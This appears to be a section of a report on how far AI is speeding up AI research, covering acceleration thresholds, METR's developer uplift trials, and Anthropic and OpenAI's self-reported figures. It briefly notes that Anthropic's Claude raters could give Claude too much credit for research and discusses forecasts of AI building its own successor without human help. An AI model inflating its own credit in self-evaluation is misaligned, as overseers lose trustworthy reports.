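Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration as a threshold that a laboratory could check. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of combined test scores and use past data on how much it rises when training compute grows. If returns to research are 1, progress would feed on itself if each additional point on the index raised the research input by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than the older model did.

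The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time do not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate is right, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, productivity would have risen by an average of only 9% per point.

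The comparison is uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and the returns are 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% average gain. The average would also hide any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would average 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and say their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

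A correction in the other direction is about as large, because research depends on chips for experiments as well as on engineers' productivity. If labour has a third of the weight and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises the research input only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. On balance, the loop was probably not strong enough by itself to accelerate progress in the period the calculation covers, but the margin is too uncertain to estimate how many model generations away the threshold was.

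### Whether an acceleration would last

Even if the loop became strong enough, it could weaken again. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model development where results are easy to check, then slows down when it reaches the parts where they are not. By Amdahl's law, reducing half of the training computation to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts can also improve only up to a limit, such as the maximum speed of a program on a given chip.

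An experiment by METR shows what the end of such a spurt might look like. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which human volunteers and researchers had long competed. The human contributors estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents' first improvements cost less, but the agents had almost stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. Extra AI labour was then worth much less than extra human labour. The agents' results came from a single run, and a more capable model could start a new spurt by finding ideas that the earlier one missed.

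The returns to research must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Forethought argues that this limit is probably far away. It expects the first AI that can do all AI research to need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. If so, much more efficient ways of learning must exist, though nobody knows whether AI could find them quickly.

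Ord raises a different objection, that the equation assumes every improvement speeds up research immediately. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help. If each cycle takes some minimum time, only a limited number fit into a year, so progress cannot become infinite by any given date, however much each cycle achieves.

Progress can still become extraordinarily fast. Suppose each generation's capability equals the previous generation's capability plus its square. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 over four generations. If each generation takes six months, this takes two years, and growth keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite. The objection therefore rules out the most extreme forecasts, but not a large break from past trends.

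Forethought replies that the loop can get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could make a training run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around a model, need no long training run. Ord accepts that the loop can shrink for a while but thinks its length is very unlikely to approach zero. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Forethought also expects training time to delay an acceleration.

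Another objection is that the estimates measure a different kind of efficiency from the one in the model. More AI workers fit on the same chips when AI systems need less compute to run, but Epoch AI's computer vision estimate measures the fall in compute needed for training. Forethought answers that both kinds of efficiency have probably improved at similar rates, and that a company can use more efficient training to make a more capable system. Ord adds that a model based on efficiency alone may understate what is possible, because it assumes that AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent.

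### Forecasting models

Forecasts of when and how fast progress will accelerate differ partly because they start from different situations. Forethought assumes that AI has already automated all AI research and that the number of chips stays constant, so its analysis is of little help in predicting when an acceleration would begin. Cunningham and colleagues start from today's mix of human and AI labour and ask how close the loop is to the threshold.

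AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both periods. An outline on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) divides the model's path into the automation of coding, the automation of "research taste" (good judgement about which research to do), and an intelligence explosion. The model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model, AI 2027. A major reason is that it predicts a smaller speed-up of AI research from AI before coding is fully automated. Small differences in this early speed-up matter because slower research delays the AI systems that would speed up research further.

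People's forecasts also depend on which event they are forecasting. In August 2025, METR asked whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

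These forecasts are compatible. Even if AI did all the research, progress would still slow after an initial burst if returns to research were low or chips were scarce. Growth could also triple for a time while people still did part of the work, if a new model suddenly raised the research input far enough.

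## What controlled studies show about time saved

Forecasts of how soon AI could accelerate its own development depend partly on how much time it saves researchers today. Researchers cannot easily judge this themselves because they rarely do the same task both with and without AI. Controlled studies compare similar work done both ways. Tasks took a fifth longer with AI in some studies and less than half as long in others, depending on the people, tasks and tools.

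### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants at random to a treatment group or a control group. Any difference in results then comes from the treatment and not from earlier differences between the groups, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. Simply comparing programmers who use AI with those who don't would mix the effect of AI with differences in skill, enthusiasm and type of work.

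An uplift trial can randomise people or tasks. If it randomises people, each participant works with AI throughout or not at all, and the trial needs many participants because one group may happen to contain the faster workers. If it randomises tasks, each participant does some with AI and some without, so differences between people largely cancel out, but everyone has to give up AI for about half their work.

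The result is usually a percentage:

*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1*

At −50%, a task that takes two hours by hand takes one hour with AI, so the AI has in effect supplied an hour of labour. This figure accounts for the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the AI's work, which an estimate based on tokens leaves out. But it applies only to the kinds of task in the trial and does not show whether those tasks were worth doing.

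AI can also slow people down, in which case the result is positive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Early trials found improvements. In a 2023 experiment, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot took about 56% less time to write a simple web server. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that in three later field experiments with 4,867 developers, access to an assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. But a web server is a textbook exercise that probably appears many times in models' training data, and developers can complete more tasks by splitting their work into smaller pieces. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*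 (2026) also points out that these trials tested tools that finish a line of code or answer questions, not agents that carry out whole tasks.

### METR's trial of early-2025 AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a METR trial, avoided the first two problems. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they made the forecasts for a task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

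The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use any AI tool on 136 of them and none on the other 110. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. These models were among the best available between February and June 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using forecasts the developers had made before the tasks were assigned.

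The developers were free to ignore AI whenever they expected it not to help. If they had always judged this correctly, access to AI could hardly have slowed them down, so they must often have used it on tasks that took them longer with it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and screen recordings. They found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about AI, and so used it too much;
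- they knew their projects very well, with an average of five years' experience on them, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best;
- the projects were large and complex, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code;
- the AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted less than 44% of what it wrote;
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

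Six other explanations seem unlikely. For example, the slowdown did not come from an unfamiliar code editor, since developers who used similar editors in both conditions were also slower with AI. It also did not depend on the statistical method. The evidence for the remaining ten was mixed or missing. For example, developers may have done more than the task required when they had AI, since they wrote 47% more code for each hour of forecast work. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others.

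The trial's 16 developers were too few to test 21 explanations separately, so the list is only suggestive. The main result is better supported, but it applies to experts working on mature code they know well. Becker and colleagues point out that AI could have greatly sped up work on new projects or unfamiliar code at the time.

### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had reduced it by 20%, so their estimate was wrong by about 40 percentage points and in the wrong direction. Outside experts were even less accurate, with 34 economists predicting an average reduction of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

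The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it seem faster.

A larger survey suggests that such beliefs are common. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4-fold and 2-fold depending on the wording of the question. We would expect this gap if people use AI for extra tasks that matter less.

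The respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. For the same period, the developers in METR's trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make their work 1.25 times as fast. In the trial, work with AI was 0.84 times as fast as work without it. The respondents did different work, and some may really have gained, but their estimates are much closer to the developers' belief than to the trial's measurement.

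METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey may also have attracted unusually keen AI users.

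There is no obvious way to correct today's claims for the error found in the 2025 trial. The measured time was 1.49 times what the developers believed, and applying that ratio would turn a claimed threefold speed-up into a twofold one. If we instead treat the error as 39 percentage points and subtract it from the claimed reduction in time, the threefold speed-up falls to about 1.4-fold. Both corrections assume that people misjudge agents in 2026 as they misjudged weaker tools in 2025. The staff surveys that AI companies use to estimate their own speed-up have the same problem.

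### The follow-up, and why its design weakened

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, the ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
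| Late 2025, the 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers now seemed to be about 1.2 times as fast with AI as without. But both late-2025 intervals are consistent with no effect, and even the swing among the returning developers could be partly due to chance.

The bigger problem was that more developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial therefore probably missed some of the developers who gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made developers harder to recruit.

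Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others abandoned tasks after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned that way.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take four and a half hours each and the other two take half an hour each. This reduces the total from 50 hours to 37, or by 26%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured reduction is 10%.

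Agents also made time harder to record. A developer might give two agents a task each and wait an hour for both. If she logs an hour for each task, the trial counts two hours for work that took her one, and underestimates the time saved. If she logs only the minutes she spent on each agent, the trial measures the demand on her time but not how long she waited for a result.

METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It considers the estimates for late 2025 a likely lower bound. That seems right for the developers and tasks METR wanted to study, because the main known biases all reduce the measured gain.

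### Trials on research tasks

The METR trials covered software maintenance, which is only part of AI research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial on a task closer to research. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers in machine learning and social science, using the papers' own code and data. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

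The manual attempts lasted 2.11 times as long as those with an agent. The true difference was probably larger, because five manual attempts reached the three-hour limit without producing a result, and no attempts with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did everything after the initial set-up without help. The participants could have spent much of that time on other work, so the agent probably saved more of their attention than the session lengths indicate.

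The agents were most useful for installing software, finding the right files and getting old code to run. These jobs are tedious for someone new to the code and require little scientific judgement. The trial did not establish whether the reproduced results were correct, so some fast attempts may have been wrong. All five participants were among the paper's authors and knew when they had an agent, so their expectations may have affected the result.

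METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot trial on machine-learning engineering. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

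Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, which removes developers' main reason for refusing to join the earlier trial. METR also chose the task, so participants could not leave out tasks where AI would help most. But the 1.8-fold result is the gain from switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the total gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, the total gain would be less than 1.8-fold.

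A speed-up measured this way can also look large when the results are nearly the same. Suppose participants with the older model were running out of ideas, so they cut the program's running time by 48% in 4.4 hours and by 50% in eight. A group that reached 50% in 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, although it was only two percentage points ahead at that time. Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar pattern in their test of how well models choose experiments.

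### How familiarity, practice and delay affect the estimates

Differences in how well people knew the code may explain much of the gap between the results of METR's first trial and the one by Nadgir and colleagues. An expert who knows where a bug is can often fix it faster than she can explain it to an AI, while a newcomer may spend an hour finding the right file. The first METR trial therefore probably underestimated the gain for a typical programmer at the time, and a trial on unfamiliar code overestimates the gain for experts. AI researchers do both kinds of work, since they know their own experiments well but also build on code from colleagues and other groups.

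Lack of practice usually makes AI look less useful than it will be once people learn to work with it, but it was probably not a major factor in METR's first trial. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, yet those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Learning to manage several agents may take longer than learning to use an editor like Cursor.

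People can also lose practice at working without AI. One developer in METR's second trial compared going back to manual work with walking across a city after getting used to taxis. If people have become slower at manual work, a trial correctly measures how much they would slow down if AI disappeared tomorrow, but it overestimates how much faster they work than they would have if AI had never existed. The second comparison is the one needed to judge whether AI has broken past trends.

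Fixed tasks can also favour AI. Researchers choosing tasks for a short experiment will tend to pick ones with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, and these suit AI.

Trials also take time to run and publish, so their results usually describe old models. METR published its first result in July 2025, soon after the trial ended, but it had tested models from before most developers used agents for whole tasks. If newer models help more, published results underestimate the current gain. This delay matters more when progress is fast, and recruiting more participants cannot fix it. Repeating a small trial with every new model may be more useful than running one large trial every two years.

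### Whether faster tasks mean more finished work

On June 12, 2026, an American export-control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to customers for 19 days. This created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changed people's access to AI much as random assignment would. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8 during the suspension.

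Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that developers merged into their projects within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). The share had little room to rise, because developers in this group were already merging 93% of their changes within a week before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developer who proposed the change had merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the changes had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the code was or how long it took to write.

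The number of changes merged each week is a better measure of output. Across six model upgrades, Hua compared developers who switched to the new model with developers who did not. Those who switched merged 2.4% more changes in the following week, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. So a typical upgrade did not immediately increase the number of finished changes by a large amount. The developers might still have made larger or more valuable changes, or finished early and done something else.

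These results are compatible with METR's 1.8-fold speed-up, because a better model may save a lot of time on the hardest tasks and almost none on the rest. METR's participants worked for hours on a hard problem where a better idea directly raises the score. Hua's developers did ordinary work that the previous model could mostly handle, and that model was newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot.

Studies of whole companies show smaller gains in finished products than in code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool increased coding productivity, but output did not rise as much. After firms adopted agents, reviewers took longer and sent a larger share of code back for changes.

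MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study, in which AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, we would expect this if coding had been about 36% of the work behind each release. Neither study randomised access to AI, so early adopters may differ from other firms and developers in ways that also affect output. Chen and Stratton reduce this problem by comparing changes over time.

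AI laboratories may lose less of the time saved on coding to later stages of the work. Much of their code is for experiments and never reaches customers, so it may need less review. But they also have to wait for chips and interpret results, and trials that measure only the time taken to finish the code don't capture either delay.

### What a study of a whole laboratory would need

To measure how much AI helps a whole laboratory, researchers would have to randomise teams and compare the value of their discoveries. The simplest design would withhold AI from some teams for a few months. METR (2026) considers experiments that compare people with and without AI difficult to organise but very informative. Volunteers may refuse to take part, but a company could require its teams to do so. The company would lose a lot of research, though, if AI is as useful as its staff believe.

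Varying which model the teams can use would be cheaper. A laboratory could give each new model to a random half of its teams a month before the rest, then multiply the gains from several releases. If each of five models made research 1.2 times as fast as the model before it, research would become about 2.5 times as fast overall. But errors would multiply too, so if every estimate were 10% too high, the total would be about 60% too high.

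A trial within a single laboratory could detect a large gain from AI but probably not a modest one, because even a large laboratory might have too few teams. Suppose that the output of similar teams typically differs by a factor of about 1.6 for reasons unrelated to AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold gain at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 24 teams with the new model and 24 without. For a 1.2-fold gain, it would need about 118 of each. Adjusting for the teams' past output would halve these numbers if past output explained half of the variation between teams.

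Teams in the same company also affect one another. If a team with AI finds a faster way to train models, the teams without AI will soon use it too, so the measured gain will be smaller than the real one. But if the teams with AI run more experiments and take chips away from the other teams, those teams will fall behind and the measured gain will be too large. To avoid both problems, the company would have to give each team a fixed supply of chips and delay sharing discoveries until the trial ended.

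The hardest part is deciding what to measure, because lines of code and numbers of experiments can rise without any extra progress. A laboratory could measure how much each team's discoveries reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. For work that can't be measured this way, senior researchers could judge the results without knowing which teams had used AI. The value of some discoveries becomes clear only in a large training run months later, so the trial would have to continue after the teams had finished their work.

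Records of how people use AI could fill some of the gaps. METR's *Notes* lists a study of 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which explored whether such records could put an upper limit on the productivity gain. Transcripts are easy to collect and cover everyday work, including the tasks that volunteers hold back from trials. But researchers still have to guess how long each task would have taken without AI, and exclude tasks that nobody would have done without it.

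## What AI companies report about AI's share of their own research

No trials cover whole laboratories, so outsiders have to rely on what AI companies publish about themselves. The published figures cover both activity, such as lines of code, and results, such as computing power saved. Activity is easier to count than results, and the reported increases in it are much larger.

### Code written by AI

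In October 2026, Anthropic filed the description of its business that American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports from the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day from July to September as in 2024. Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, or say how much of Claude's code went into use without human edits.

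Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more detail about the company's earlier figures. As of May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the number had stayed level.

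Claude's true share is probably higher than 90%. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code in the third quarter, the other 10% would still be 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to type more than they used to. If they wrote only as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%. Much of the remainder may not be human work. In May, Anthropic explained that its tracking software missed some of Claude's lines, and that other programs had generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

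A broader definition can also make the share look larger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines closer to 50%. The share was closer to 90% only if the count included all useful code, such as scripts run once and thrown away.

Different definitions may also explain part of the rise from eight times the 2024 level to 45 times. The first figure describes merged lines of code from a typical engineer. The second is an average of undefined contributions, which a few people running many agents can raise substantially. If both figures measure the same thing, code output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Better models could account for some of that growth.

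### Why more code may add little research

Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800. Of these, 200 are the kind she wrote before, and 600 are extra tests, small tools and tidying worth a tenth as much per line. She merges eight times as much code, but it is worth only 2.6 times as much. Redwood Research also cited the lower value of extra code when it guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Anthropic itself calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

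Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the amount of code grew, so a Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can be merged. The company tested this reviewer on past failures of its claude.ai website and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the fixes count as four years of labour if measured by the human hours they would replace. But Anthropic had left the errors unfixed for lack of time, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's pay.

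Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 people and examined records of how staff used Claude Code. According to *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, an outside summary of the study, 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done otherwise. About 9% of tasks fixed minor annoyances.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do the work of a research intern and March 2028 for a more advanced AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

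That definition does not specify how often the system must succeed. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and tasks of several days probably needed more help. The agents may still count as interns, since human interns need help too. But meeting the goal is weak evidence of progress, because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met.

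OpenAI's usage figures include 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many people they could replace. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of computing a day, compared with about $600 for the median researcher, so the average depends heavily on a minority of heavy users. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain its computers.

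OpenAI also used Epoch AI's categories of AI research work to classify the tokens its agents produced. In January 2026, most tokens went to writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though. An agent may need hundreds of thousands of tokens to write a program but only a few dozen to recommend abandoning the project. A small share of tokens could therefore have a large influence on decisions. But the small share is consistent with the company's own account, in which people still set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue.

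A less obvious sign of AI labour is that researchers are asking one another for less help. Posts to one of OpenAI's main technical support channels fell during 2026, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Several teams saw fewer researchers come to their office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Better documentation or more reliable software could also reduce requests for help. But this decline is harder to inflate than a count of code, and it reflects work that colleagues used to do.

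### When Claude "leads" the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Leading research and development is a stricter test than writing code. Claude was already writing about half of Anthropic's merged code in 2025, but it led almost none of the company's research and development in early 2026. Work in which Claude only follows a person's detailed instructions therefore must count for little in the estimate. People still supervised the work even when Claude led it.

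The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could give Claude too much credit. The low February figure is some evidence against this, because it would have been at least about 5% if the raters had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led. This assumes that Anthropic used the same method for both months and that the work was equally easy to rate. It may be harder to tell who led a long project on which a researcher and several agents worked together.

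Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether its coding sessions succeed. By Claude's ratings, its success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The company reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago, which supports the upward trend but doesn't confirm the exact figure. The success rate can also change when people give Claude different tasks.

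In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged each suggestion against what the researcher had done. The test included a check for bias in this judge. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

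The company repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge did not simply prefer answers from AI. The two results also suggest that researchers still had better judgement overall. A model that won 64% of comparisons on mistaken decisions and 20% on good ones would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two thirds of researchers' decisions were mistaken. This calculation assumes that every decision resembles those in one of the two tests.

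### From staff estimates to the pace of research

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, to avoid counting extra work they did because AI made it easier. Respondents still had to guess how much they would have produced without AI, since they no longer worked that way. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

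A fourfold gain for each person would not make the whole company's research four times as fast. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Nobody has measured how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress by making staff more productive would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. If that gain was fourfold, staff would have to become 40 times as productive for progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and offers a guess that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at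 about eightfold.

We can compare these views by assuming that each doubling of labour speeds up progress by a fixed percentage. A fourfold gain in labour would then make progress 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's conversion, 1.6 times by the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times by Redwood Research's. All three are below 2, so the survey and the Risk Report could both be right. But a year's progress would take about nine months at 1.3 times the speed and less than seven at 1.8.

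### Results that companies can measure

Google DeepMind has reported savings in computing resources and training time from AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in May 2025. These savings do not depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with an automatic test, and builds further changes on the best ones. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

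By Amdahl's law, that calculation can have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved little more than that. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a large training run, but if software efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve would have had to make many such discoveries to change the trend noticeably.

The savings measure the value of the discoveries, but not how much labour AI supplied. Google DeepMind said speeding up such calculations took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. The method also needs an automatic test, so it suits the parts of research where results are easy to check.

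Anthropic's test of this skill shows much larger gains, because it starts from code with a lot of room for improvement. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the figures do not represent real training speed-ups. Google's engineers had already worked hard on Gemini's code, so a 1% saving there may have been harder to achieve than a large one on Anthropic's test.

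In April 2026, Anthropic also published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

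The agents designed all the experiments, which makes this stronger evidence of research ability than a measure of how much code AI writes. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A company would have gained much less from the solution than the 97% score suggests.

### Growth compared with hiring

The table sets the companies' figures beside the growth in Anthropic's staff.

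| Measure | Reported figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic headcount | 5.6-fold growth | End of 2024 to September 2026 |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day | Over 45-fold growth | 2024 to third quarter of 2026 |
| Research and development led by Claude | From under 1% to 26% | February to August 2026 |
| Agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | From under 1 to 3.1 | Before June to mid-August 2026 |
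| Anthropic researchers' estimate of their output | About 4 times that without AI | March 2026 |
| Anthropic's estimate of its research pace | Faster, but less than twice that without AI | August 2026 |

The growth in code comes on top of hiring. If the number of engineers grew as fast as Anthropic's total staff, the company's engineers together now contribute about 250 times as much code a day as they did in 2024. Hiring alone could not plausibly have produced that increase. The last two figures, which are closer to what matters for AI progress, are far smaller.

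The share of work that Claude leads gives a more useful comparison with hiring. Suppose a laboratory had 100 researchers in February and grew at Anthropic's average rate of 2.7-fold a year. By August it would have about 164. If they led 74% of the work and Claude led the other 26%, Claude's contribution would equal that of about 58 more researchers. Over those six months, AI would have added nearly as much labour as the roughly 64 researchers hired.

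This comparison is rough because it assumes that a unit of work led by Claude is worth as much as one led by a person, and it leaves out Claude's help on projects that people lead. Still, it suggests that AI's contribution had just become large enough to visibly change the growth of the total. A further rise in the share would matter much more, because at 50% the work led by Claude would equal all the work led by people, and at 80% it would be four times as much.

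### Reasons to overstate and understate

Anthropic published several of these figures while preparing to sell shares. It submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, 2026, and the public version followed in October. Mowshowitz reads the public version as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. High figures for Claude's share of research make the plan look more credible. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding agents, so reports of how much their own staff use them serve as advertising.

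The risk of lawsuits over false statements to investors discourages a company from inventing numbers, but it does little to discourage the company from choosing a flattering measure or leaving a term undefined. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the regulator does not vouch for the document's accuracy. According to Montoro, Anthropic also acknowledges that several of its operating measures have not been verified by a third party.

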